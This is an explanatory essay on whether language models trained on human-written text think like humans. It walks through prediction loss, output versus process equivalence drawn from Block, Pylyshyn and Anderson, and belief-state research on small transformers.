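# Predicting human thought and thinking like a human: what language models learn from records of human minds

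## What it means to train on a record of human thought

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. To make one, a company gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of tunable numbers, called weights) until it predicts that text well. People wrote most of the text, so it preserves some of what they were thinking. Whether a system that learns to predict this record also comes to think as people do is an open question with practical consequences.

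Researchers disagree rather sharply about what it means to train on a record of human thought. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call language models arguably "the most predictive models of human cognition available", and object that critics still dismiss them as "just next-token predictors". That phrase accurately describes the main training task, which is simple enough to explain in full.

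### Tokens, loss and sampling

A language model predicts tokens, which are chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers who use these models. The model therefore receives human writing in a different form from the one people read. For example, it receives "strawberry" as one or more tokens rather than as ten letters, which is why models until recently miscounted the r's.

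Given some opening text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

Training can score such guesses because the text already contains the true next word. The score, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. Another of the textbook's sentences begins "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", and the next word is "flowers". If the model gives "flowers" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, the surprise of one fair coin toss. If it gives "flowers" only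 0.05, the loss is −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.32 bits, a little more than the surprise of four heads in a row. Dividing the probability by ten always adds about 3.32 bits, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

The prediction loss is the average of these scores over a whole run of text:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(true next token | all the tokens before it)

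Here T is the number of tokens, and a lower loss is better. If the two guesses above were the whole text, the loss would be (1 + 4.32) / 2 = 2.66 bits per token. Only the probability of the true token enters the sum, so a model that had put most of its probability on "blossoms" would get no credit for making a sensible guess. The formula also has no term for how the network arrived at its probabilities.

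After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. After the model makes a prediction at one position, the training program discards it and supplies the true text up to the next position, which Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. The network therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes during this training, which matters when comparing it with people.

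To write text, a program has to choose one token at a time. In a process called sampling, it draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text so far, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. The person running the model can first sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. How varied a model's answers look beside the answers of a hundred people therefore depends partly on the temperature someone chose.

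### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has had predictive training and no further training. It continues text, which is different from answering questions. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the later stages of training, that a base model asked for the capital of France may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because on the web one quiz question tends to follow another.

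Developers then train the model further. They first have it predict good responses to instructions, which is still prediction but on a much narrower set of text. They may then collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better and train the model to give the kind people prefer. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a maths problem or a piece of code, a program grades them, and the update makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. This changes the standard, because an attempt is now rewarded for being right, whether or not any person would have solved the problem that way.

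It is hard to say how much each stage of training contributes to a finished model. The Allen Institute for AI published the whole training history of its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first and largest stage. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives about 45 billion for everything after the base model, less than one per cent as much. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, though, because a small amount of well-aimed training can change behaviour a lot. In Verma's experiments, which ran on a handful of processors, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. The training seems to have made the model better at selecting among things it could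 already do. This may not hold for the largest systems, where companies spend far more on this stage.

The boundary is also less clear than the names suggest, because base models now usually learn from something besides ordinary human prose. Before the Olmo team called its base model finished, it trained the network on a further 100 billion tokens that included instructions and written-out chains of reasoning, to prepare it for the later stages.

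### The question as Max H put it

In *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, an essay posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in May, Max H (2023) argues that a system can predict a process well even if the workings behind its predictions are not structured like that process. Training a language model on human-written text therefore does not, by itself, imply that the model thinks like a human. The claim covers only a single step, in which the model computes probabilities for the next token or the next few. Max H sets aside long conversations, step-by-step written reasoning and programs that call a model in a loop.

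Max H argues that language models learn to predict logs of human thoughts, although people often describe them as "trained on human thoughts". In computing, a log is a file in which a program records a small part of what it has done. A log of thought is any record that thinking leaves behind, such as a finished article, a recording of somebody reasoning aloud, or a brain scan. One commenter replied that the distinction makes no formal difference, because each entry in such a log corresponds to a thought. This seems to overlook how much thinking an entry can omit. A writer may spend a week on a paragraph and throw away six drafts, leaving only the seventh in the log.

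Text also depends on more than its writers. Max H quotes another forum author, Cleo Nardo, who suggests imagining that "the text on the internet was written by the entire universe", with humans as the part that touches the keyboard. If a farmer's diary says "Frost again last night, lost the beans," the generating process, meaning whatever produced those words, is the farmer deciding what to write, together with the frost and the beans.

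Suppose two systems work from the earlier pages of the diary. An imitator only has to write another believable entry. A predictor has to assign probabilities to what this farmer wrote next on this particular day, beans or peas, and it loses points if it favored beans and the farmer wrote peas. Developers train a language model as a predictor, but anyone who samples from it uses it as an imitator, so the two roles are easy to confuse. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) uses the difference to argue for a much stronger claim, that predicting human text is a harder task than being human.

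Max H's own argument uses thought experiments. In the first, aliens train a model of the usual design on their own civilisation's internet. The model might think like an alien, which would mean that the training data shape its thinking. Or it might predict alien text with much the same machinery that our models use on ours, which would mean that the network's design and the prediction task shape its thinking instead. Max H does not choose between these possibilities, and allows that human brains, alien brains and both models might all turn out to be alike in some important sense.

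In a variation on this, one model learns from human and alien text together, with no translations between them. If it could translate anyway, would it be doing what a person does? Max H compares this to a demonstration in which the linguist Daniel Everett works out a language by talking with one of its speakers, though the two have no language in common. To Max H, that looks very unlike a network producing a translation one token at a time.

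In the second thought experiment, a model is trained to predict the next chunk of a long series of fMRI scans instead of text. The scans, which track blood flow as a proxy for brain activity, are cut up and encoded as tokens. Max H concedes more here than elsewhere. He grants that, with good enough scanners and enough data, such a model might mimic the output of human thinking better than current models do, and parts of its internal organisation might come to resemble a brain's. How much the scans would add depends on what they capture.

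In the third case, a model learns only from the printed output of computer programs, and then has to continue a log file it has not seen before. It could do this in at least two ways: by forming a hypothesis about the program that wrote the log, building a model of that program and running it, or by storing many logs and interpolating between them. Max H expects something closer to the second, but grants that early layers of a network could represent the program and later layers could work through a few of its steps. Even a model that ran the program might not run it the way the computer does. A person who works out what a few lines of Python will print, for example, does not translate them into machine code and execute the instructions one at a time. This is the clearest of the cases because the generating process is completely known, so anyone can inspect the program and, in principle,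 the network, and compare them.

Max H explains shared mistakes the same way. In his example, a transcript of a Python session sets a variable to 3, the computer reports its value as 4, and the user asks for the value again. The task is to predict the next output, but there is no right answer, since either the transcript is fake or something is broken. If a person and a model both say 4, Max H attributes the agreement to the vagueness of the task and their roughly equal skill at it. The forum user who inspired the example, faul_sname, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that a model does the same sort of thing as a person making a snap judgment. As a test, he proposed playing the same unfamiliar stream of data to a person and an untrained network to see whether they make mistakes in the same places.

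### What the essay concedes

The essay's title is stronger than its argument. Max H concludes that the thought experiments show that a surface likeness between the outputs of current models and those of people does not imply human-like cognition, but do not show definitively that future models will lack it. A footnote adds that there are far fewer ways to be right than to be wrong, and that very capable systems may or may not have to converge on similar ways of being right. The models of 2023 also differed in kind from later ones. Max H's examples come from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning on reasoning.

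A model's training on prediction also does not show that it doesn't really think. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, points out that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is just doing the sum. We cannot infer what happens inside a trained system from what its training rewarded, so somebody has to examine the system itself.

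### Why the answer matters

A person who is kind, careful or stubborn in familiar situations tends to be the same in strange ones, because the same memories, motives and limits are at work. We extend this expectation to anything that talks like a person. If a model reaches its human-sounding answers by steps like ours, the expectation may be reasonable, and we should expect our failings along with our virtues. If it reaches them by a different route that fits the same record, it could differ from humans in the situations the record covers least. Researchers who use models in place of people need to know which route a model takes, and so does a company that gives a model a job without supervision. Barolo's guide, for example, works through a simulation of social media in which every user is a model.

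Verma describes a small case of this. His team wanted a model that could use a search engine, so they trained it on thousands of traces in which an expert searched, found the results inadequate, searched again with a better query and only then answered. The model's output came to look just like the traces. But when its first search on a real question returned mediocre results, it answered anyway. Verma thinks it had learned what searching looks like without learning when a second search is worthwhile. The close match between its output and the experts' could not have revealed this gap. This is one anecdote about one model, and a larger model might well have searched again.

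## Deciding what would count as having learned human cognition

Verma's search model produced text like the experts' without the judgement behind it. Philosophers and psychologists met this problem long before language models existed, usually when they asked whether a theory of the mind described how people think or only gave the right answers. Two systems have output equivalence if they give the same responses to the same inputs, and process equivalence if they also reach those responses by the same kind of internal steps, with the same limits and errors. Anyone who asks whether a model thinks like a human has to decide whether they mean output equivalence, process equivalence or something in between.

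### Two programs that add

Suppose two programs add pairs of two-digit numbers. The first, Column, uses the method children learn at school. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. The second, Table, stores a list of all 8,100 possible pairs with answers that somebody worked out beforehand. For 47 + 38, it looks up the pair and prints 85. A tester could try all 8,100 problems and find no difference between the two programs' answers.

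A stopwatch would reveal a difference between Column and Table. Column takes two steps for 42 + 35, one for each column, and three for 47 + 38, because it also has to add a carry. Table takes one step for either. Overall speed depends partly on the machine, so the more useful clue to each one's method is how its time changes from problem to problem. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, a set of class notes from 1998, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn asks why a calculator might be especially fast at finding the logarithm of 1. One possible explanation is that its makers stored that answer in advance.

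The programs also fail differently when damaged. If a fault makes Column drop the 1 it carries from the units to the tens, it gives 75 for 47 + 38. Its answers are exactly ten too low on the 3,645 problems that need this carry, and it gets the other 4,455 right. A fault that wipes one entry from Table makes it fail on one problem. Wiping 3,645 entries at random would cause as many failures, but they would have no connection with carrying, so a teacher could tell the programs apart from their marked test papers alone.

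Column can also add three-digit numbers, such as 347 and 238, by adding one more column, provided its programmer wrote it to continue until the digits run out. Table has no entries for three-digit numbers and would need another 900 × 900 = 810,000 to cover them. Each further digit multiplies that number by a hundred.

Column relies on memory too, since it has to get 7 + 8 = 15 from somewhere, most likely a small table of single-digit sums. The same is true of people. Hussain and colleagues make this point against critics who say that models merely reproduce memorised patterns: people often rely on memory in tasks that look like pure reasoning. Finding stored answers inside a model therefore settles little until somebody works out how much of its performance depends on them. (Real language models have their own ways of adding, which researchers have partly traced.)

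### Four possible criteria

The example suggests four standards for judging whether a model has learned human cognition, roughly in order of strictness.

| Criterion | What would show it | What could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on familiar inputs | The model agrees with people on questions like those in its training text | Memorised answers |
| Same outputs, errors, timing and limits on unfamiliar inputs | New problems become slow, hard or impossible for both in the same places | Learned imitation of human slips, or a task that is hard for any system |
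| Similar internal representations | Both systems draw the same distinctions internally and treat the same things as alike | Likeness already present in the inputs, or information that the system holds but never uses |
| Same causal organisation of steps | Changing an intermediate step alters the later steps and the answer in the same way in both | A description so coarse that quite different mechanisms fit it |

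Table meets the first standard as a copy of Column but fails the second when someone times its answers. A programmer could store a delay beside each answer, longer where the sum involves a carry, and replace some of the answers with mistakes that schoolchildren make. On two-digit numbers, this version would pass tests of timing and errors, but it would still have no answer to 347 + 238, which is why the second criterion requires unfamiliar inputs. A language model might learn a similar imitation without anyone intending it, because its training text includes many human mistakes and a lot of writing about what people find difficult.

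The third and fourth criteria require examining how a system works internally. Suppose the disguised Table also keeps the word "carry" beside each entry that involves one. A researcher who searched its memory would find carrying represented there, just as in Column. The researcher would have to change the word to discover that it does nothing. Deleting Table's note changes none of its answers, whereas deleting Column's carried 1 lowers the answer by ten. The order of steps can also differ. Many people add in their heads from the left, making 70 from the tens and 15 from the units and then adding the two, so they use much the same parts as Column in a different order.

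### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a lookup table large enough to carry on a conversation. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a questioner might type, whatever goes on inside it. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart.

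Block points out that only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour. A large team could in principle list them all and keep those in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by settling on what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the questioner types a sentence, a machine storing this list finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the questioner replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It would pass any one-hour test, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers supplied the wit in its replies. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

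The obvious objection is that Block's machine would be too large to build. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences to the hour. An hour's conversation then has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A defender could amend the claim so that intelligence requires giving sensible replies without such explosive growth in resources. Block answers that this amendment concedes his point, since it is a condition on what happens inside the machine.

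The argument succeeds against output equivalence as a definition, but it doesn't show that a language model resembles the machine. No network could store more than a vanishing fraction of those conversations, so a model must do more than look up the reply when it answers an unfamiliar question. Block's practical variant is a more realistic worry. It combines a smaller stock of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. Such a hybrid might converse as well as most people for quite a while, since people get bored, misread things and change the subject.

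### Pylyshyn's test of method

Psychologists needed a way to tell such cases apart by experiment, and Pylyshyn (1984) sets one out in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*. He calls a model weakly equivalent to a person if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs. A strongly equivalent model also uses the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. He calls these operations and the system's other fixed resources its functional architecture.

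Pylyshyn's main test of whether two programs run the same algorithm is how the number of steps grows as the input changes. A computer that can jump straight to a named item in memory needs about the same number of steps however many items it holds. A Turing machine, which keeps its symbols in a line on a tape, can imitate this method, but by his account the number of steps then rises with the square of the number of stored strings, so doubling the strings quadruples the steps. Programs whose step counts grow so differently aren't running the same algorithm in his sense, even if they always give the same output. The test can't show that two algorithms are the same, because the step counts of different algorithms may happen to grow alike.

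Psychologists can't count the steps in a person's thinking, so they use reaction time as a stand-in. Pylyshyn cautions that reaction time can also depend on other things. A computer may be slow because a disk arm had farther to travel, which has nothing to do with the algorithm. People asked to scan a mental image may take as long as they believe it would take to scan the real thing, in which case the times reflect their beliefs and show little about the mechanism.

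Errors can be just as informative. Pylyshyn describes work by Brown, Burton and VanLehn on children's subtraction, in which the researchers made sense of apparently silly mistakes by assuming many small, specific rules. People can also report their intermediate thoughts aloud, though they miss some steps and invent others afterwards. Textbooks still teach this approach. For example, *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of an introduction to cognitive psychology, covers relative complexity, errors and intermediate states as evidence for a theory of how the mind performs a task.

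Pylyshyn's other test, which he calls cognitive penetrability, is that the basic machinery of a mind shouldn't change merely because its owner learns a new fact or adopts a new goal. This test applies well to language models. Suppose a model forgets the middle of a long list when a user asks it to play an ordinary person, but recalls the whole list when asked to be accurate. The forgetting was then part of the performance, so it isn't evidence of a limit on the model's memory.

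Timing is harder to compare, because a standard language model does about as much computation for an easy token as for a hard one. Researchers have to compare human reaction times with something else, and *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models* (Shah and Varma, 2025) reviews the options. One is to use the probability a model gives a word as a measure of how long people will take to read it. Another is to use the similarity between a model's internal encodings of two numbers as a measure of how long people will take to say which is larger. People are slower when the numbers are close together, and models encode close numbers more similarly, so the model shows the human pattern if greater similarity stands for a longer decision. The match depends on accepting that substitution, because nobody timed the model making a decision. Shah and Varma warn that such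 indirect links leave it unclear whether the model explains anything about people.

### Anderson's argument that behaviour is not enough

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), the psychologist John Anderson had already argued that behaviour could never settle some of these questions. Psychologists were debating what people have in their heads when they picture something. Some thought it was a kind of picture, and others thought it was a set of abstract statements describing the scene. Anderson proved that a theory of one kind can predict the same behaviour as a theory of the other.

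Take a theory in which the mind encodes a stimulus s as a picture E(s), transforms the picture by an operation T, and then reads off a response by an operation D. The response is D(T(E(s))). Now suppose that a rule f turns each picture into its own distinct set of statements, and that f⁻¹ turns the statements back into the picture. A rival theory that stores only statements can use these three operations:

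E\*(s) = f(E(s))

T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

When the rival runs its operations in order, each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it. This leaves D(T(E(s))), so the rival gives the same response as the original to every stimulus. The rival also takes one step for each step of the original, so it will reproduce the reaction times too if its operations are fast enough.

Taken literally, T\* turns the statements into a picture and back again, which looks like cheating. Anderson's example shows that a statement theory can sometimes avoid this conversion. In experiments by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture theory, the mind can store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotate the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. In a statement theory, it can store a list of lines,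 lengths and angles, and change the angle of tilt in the same small steps. Both theories predict the same answers after the same number of steps.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions, because differences in representation can change performance in kind. Pylyshyn replied that unlimited numbers of theories fit any finite set of observations, including theories in which the Earth is flat, and scientists choose among them anyway. In *Rules and Representations*, a 1988 talk, Pylyshyn describes two theories that predict the same reaction times. One uses an equation to predict each time, and the other bases it on how many operations the process takes. Pylyshyn says no working psychologist would treat the two as equally good.

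That last reply works against the disguised Table with its stored delays, but not really against Anderson's mimic, which performs a matching operation at every step. The proof is still narrower than it looks, because the mimic copies the steps of the original, so the proof leaves only the format of each step undetermined. It is therefore a serious problem for the third criterion and a much smaller one for the fourth. Anderson more or less accepted this, and agreed with the feeling that once the operations correspond, the difference between the two theories becomes almost meaningless.

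He also accepted that other considerations might narrow the choice. If people handle pictures faster than words, anyone who thinks the mind uses a single format has to assume that it handles words more slowly than it could, which would be absurdly wasteful. He thought such evidence might show how many formats there are, but that only decisive physiological data could show what they are like. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further and argues that we can't use processing times or verbal reports to decide between computational theories unless the states in those theories correspond to types of brain state.

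Studying a language model removes half of this difficulty, because a researcher who has the weights can read and change every internal value, which nobody could do with Anderson's subjects. The human half of the comparison still depends on experiments like the one with letters, and on brain recordings that capture only part of the brain's activity.

A test of process equivalence must also specify how finely to compare the processes. The vision scientist David Marr separated three levels of description: what a system computes, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical machinery. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, notes that Pylyshyn and Anderson each proposed parallel schemes. Process equivalence concerns the middle level, so a silicon chip doesn't fail the test for lacking neurons. But the middle level can be described in more or less detail.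 Column and Table both "find the answer and print it", so a description that coarse hides how they differ. In a description that listed every movement of data in memory, carrying would no longer appear as a step.

### If capable minds converge

All this assumes that a difference in process matters, but Block himself denies that it always does. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles. Concluding that the Martians were never intelligent would, he says, be "crude human chauvinism". His argument rules out some processes as intelligent, such as reading from a list, but doesn't require that intelligence work the way it does in humans.

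People also differ in how they think. Some add numbers starting from the left and others from the right, and we count both as thinking. Hussain and colleagues ask critics to hold models and people to the same standard, so a test of process equivalence shouldn't require a model's methods to match a person's more closely than one person's methods match another's.

A stronger version of this view holds that capable minds will tend to become alike because, as Max H conceded, there are fewer ways to be right than to be wrong. Hussain and colleagues give a reason to expect this of language models in particular. People's aims shape what they write, so a model that represents those aims should predict the writing better. Addition lends the idea some support. Any compact method that works on numbers of every length has to account for carries somehow, so the longer the sums a program can do, the fewer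 methods it could be using.

However, a system that adds correctly need not add as a child does. Computer chips add in binary, and many work out several carries at once. Convergence of this kind also gives no reason to expect shared mistakes, because two systems under pressure to be right could come to give the same correct answers but make very different errors. If the view is correct, minds said to have "a different kind of cognition" may not differ deeply in what they understand, but may still differ greatly in how they go wrong.

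### Matching the criterion to the purpose

Output equivalence is often enough for a researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents, as long as it covers the spread of people's answers as well as the average. Shah and Varma defend this use, arguing that prediction matters more than explanation here and that success on many tasks builds confidence about the next. How much confidence is justified depends on the next task. Table gets 8,100 problems right in a row, then fails on the first three-digit sum. If the survey concerns a policy nobody has written about yet, the researcher needs a model that meets the second criterion.

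Explaining human minds takes more than predicting what people do. If nobody understands how a model predicts the time people take to read a sentence, psychologists have to explain the model as well as the readers. The fourth criterion is the right goal for this purpose. Finding similar representations in the model and in people is a useful step towards meeting it, provided that someone checks that the model uses them.

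Predicting a model's own behavior is different again, because the model doesn't have to resemble a person. Someone who knows that Column carries can predict what it will do with 347 + 238 without running it, and could do the same for a program that used a method no human ever has, if they knew its method. In practice, nobody understands a large model that well. An employer who trusts a model with the accounts because it talks like a careful bookkeeper needs the model to be careful in the same unusual cases as a bookkeeper would be, and establishing that requires at least the second criterion.

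## Working out what the prediction loss rewards

Predictive training only lowers the prediction loss, so any likeness to people that wouldn't lower the loss has to come about some other way. For example, the training includes no test of whether a model is careful in the same unusual cases as a human bookkeeper. A little algebra shows which differences between a model and a person raise the loss and which leave it unchanged.

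### The floor under the loss

Suppose the farmer with the diary follows the words "lost the" with "beans" three times in four and "peas" the rest of the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit whichever word comes. A model that gives "beans" 0.75 and "peas" 0.25 has a loss of 0.42 bits on "beans" and 2 bits on "peas", which averages 0.81. A model that gives "beans" 0.9 and "peas" 0.1 has a loss of only 0.15 bits on "beans" but 3.32 bits on "peas", which averages 0.94. The model whose probabilities match the farmer's true frequencies has the lowest average loss.

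This holds in general. Let P(x) be the probability that the generating process produces x next, and Q(x) the probability that the model gives to x. The loss on x is −log₂ Q(x), and x turns up with probability P(x), so

expected loss = Σ P(x) × (−log₂ Q(x))

Adding and subtracting log₂ P(x) inside the sum splits it into two parts:

expected loss = Σ P(x) × (−log₂ P(x)) + Σ P(x) × log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

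The left-hand sum is the entropy of the data, which is the same for every model. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. Training can therefore lower the loss only by reducing the divergence. For the farmer, the entropy is 0.81 bits and the fifty-fifty model has a divergence of 0.19 bits.

In a language model, both quantities depend on the text so far. In *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, Hong (2026) writes the floor as the entropy of the next token given all the earlier ones, and proves that the loss exceeds this floor by a divergence whenever the model's internal state merges histories that call for different predictions. The floor still assumes that the predictor knows only the text. The farmer has walked round the field and knows which crop the frost killed, and so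 has little uncertainty about the next word. A model at the floor predicts as well as anyone could from the diary alone, which is less well than the farmer could.

A model that predicts text perfectly can also imitate it perfectly. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text, and Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) note in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* that any distribution over texts also breaks down into next-token probabilities. If a model has no divergence, sampling from it one token at a time at temperature 1 produces every possible text exactly as often as the generating process does, so no test of the outputs could tell the two apart. Only the frequencies match, so the model may still write "peas" on a day when the farmer wrote "beans".

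Real models fall short of this, and small shortfalls add up. A model that is 0.01 bits per token above the floor is 10 bits above it over a thousand tokens. A genuine text of that length would typically be about a thousand times more probable under the true process than under the model. But nobody knows the entropy of human writing, so we can't tell from a model's loss how far the model is above the floor.

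### Work the writer did off the page

A hash function scrambles a piece of text into a code of fixed length. Computing the code is quick, but with a good hash function, the only practical way to recover the original text, called the plaintext, is to try candidates until one matches. Suppose a web page lists pairs of hashes and plaintexts. The writer makes each pair with almost no effort by picking one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible plaintexts at random (20 random bits), computing its hash, and printing the hash before the plaintext.

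A predictor reads each hash before its plaintext. If no two plaintexts share a hash, the hash determines the plaintext, so the plaintext's entropy given the hash is zero. A predictor that can't invert the hash can only spread its probability evenly over the million or so candidates, which gives a loss of about 20 bits. One that can invert the hash has a loss of zero. The loss therefore keeps rewarding improvement long after a model has every skill the writer used. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives lists of hashes followed by their plaintexts as an example, along with lists of numbers followed by their two prime factors, and infers that predictive training is unlikely to produce human ways of thinking.

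If the writer prints the plaintext first, the difficulty disappears. Every predictor then has a loss of 20 bits on the plaintext, and any predictor that can compute the hash forwards has no loss on the hash. The information is the same, but the order on the page changes the work a predictor has to do. People often print results before the work that led to them. Mathematicians state a theorem above its proof, and scientific papers open with their findings.

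The hash is a special case because the visible text determines what comes next. When a predictor has to guess an experiment's result or tomorrow's news, some of the loss remains however much it computes, because the earlier text doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (1994), Kearns and colleagues distinguished a generator, which turns random bits into samples from a distribution, from an evaluator, which takes a sample and returns its probability. A generator can easily produce the list of hashes. An evaluator can also easily handle complete pairs by hashing the plaintext and returning 1 in 1,048,576 if the codes match and zero if they don't. A language model has a harder job because it must also evaluate unfinished text, such as a hash whose plaintext is still to come.

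A language model meets the same obstacle when it writes such a list as when it predicts one. Writing token by token, it samples a hash first and then has to produce the matching plaintext. It can't have picked the plaintext beforehand and stored it, because the only random choices in sampling are the tokens themselves, and the network always calculates the same probabilities from the same text. A person with a notepad can choose a plaintext, compute its hash and then write the pair in the required order. A model can do the same if it can write out private working before it answers, as many current models do. The obstacle therefore applies to a network's single steps, and a system built around the network can often avoid it.

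Although the loss rewards inverting hashes, training may not produce a network that can do it. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to lower the loss a little, and a nearly correct method for inverting a good hash function doesn't lower it at all. With plaintexts this short, a network could instead store every plaintext with its hash. The hashes would take up about 34 megabytes at 256 bits each, and the network would earn the full reward, as Table earned its marks for addition.

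### A source with two states

A writer can also have something in mind that never appears on the page. Researchers often study this with a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Suppose a source has two states, A and B. From A it always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance. From B it either emits 1 and stays, or emits 0 and moves to A, with equal chance. A typical stretch of output is 1101110111101.

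Running this source requires remembering one thing, whether it is in A or B. A predictor sees only the symbols and has to work out the state. A 0 shows that the source has just moved to A, so a predictor can start there with a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B. If the next symbol is 1, half of A's weight stays in A and half moves to B. Half of B's weight stays in B, and the other half drops out because it belonged to the case in which a 0 appeared:

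new A = A/2

new B = A/2 + B/2

After one 1 the weights are 1/2 and 1/2, after two they are 1/4 and 2/4, and after three they are 1/8 and 3/8. After n ones they are 1/2ⁿ and n/2ⁿ, so the probability that the source is in B is n/(n+1). The probability that the next symbol is 0 is half of that, which gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on towards 1/2, starting from n = 0. No two of these are equal, so an exact predictor needs a separate state for every possible number of ones, and therefore infinitely many states, even though two are enough to generate the sequence.

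A predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states. The general theory, computational mechanics, groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the whole future. *Computational Mechanics*, which sets out the theory, shows that these groups, called causal states, hold everything needed for the best possible prediction, and that nothing simpler predicts as well. In *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) analyse the source above, a standard example, with the symbols 0 and 1 exchanged, and confirm that it has infinitely many causal states. Most of these states are rare, so the average memory they require is finite. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) puts it at about 2.71 bits, compared with 1 bit for the generator's two states.

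For this source, it is easy to calculate how much a longer memory improves prediction. *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that* (2017) gives the lowest achievable loss as 0.678 bits per symbol.

| What the predictor knows | Average loss, bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Only that a quarter of the symbols are 0 | 0.811 |
| The last symbol | 0.689 |
| The last two symbols | 0.680 |
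| All the symbols so far | 0.678 |
| The hidden state itself | 0.500 |

Remembering one symbol brings nearly all of the benefit. Learning the endless states beyond the second symbol lowers the loss by only 0.002 bits, so training puts little pressure on a network to learn them. No predictor can match the last row, because that requires seeing the hidden state.

Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, found the same imbalance in an even simpler case. They imagine a fox predicting the path of a fleeing mouse, and ask whether the mouse needs less memory to generate the path than the fox needs to predict it. In one of their examples, each coin toss depends very slightly on the toss before. An exact predictor must always remember the last toss, which takes a full bit however weak the dependence. A generator can spend nearly all its time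 in a state that tosses a fair coin and leave only to produce an occasional deviation, so it needs almost no memory on average. The gap in memory is widest when the tosses are nearly independent, which is also when remembering the last toss improves prediction least.

The two-state source is about the smallest case in which two systems match in output but differ in process. At any moment, the generator is in either state A or state B. After three ones, a perfect predictor puts three quarters of its weight on B and a quarter on A, and it draws its next symbol from that mixture. Similarly, when a model writes as a person whose mood is unclear from the text, the person is in one mood, but the model's estimate may be spread over several.

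### Looking for belief states in trained networks

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a real network tracks belief states. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, on data from a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point, and the points for an ideal predictor's beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

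The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, 64 numbers at each position in the text, and looked for fixed weighted sums of those numbers that would give the ideal belief. When they plotted the results, the fractal appeared. It had emerged gradually over training, and it also appeared in data they had not used to fit the weights. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the plotted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

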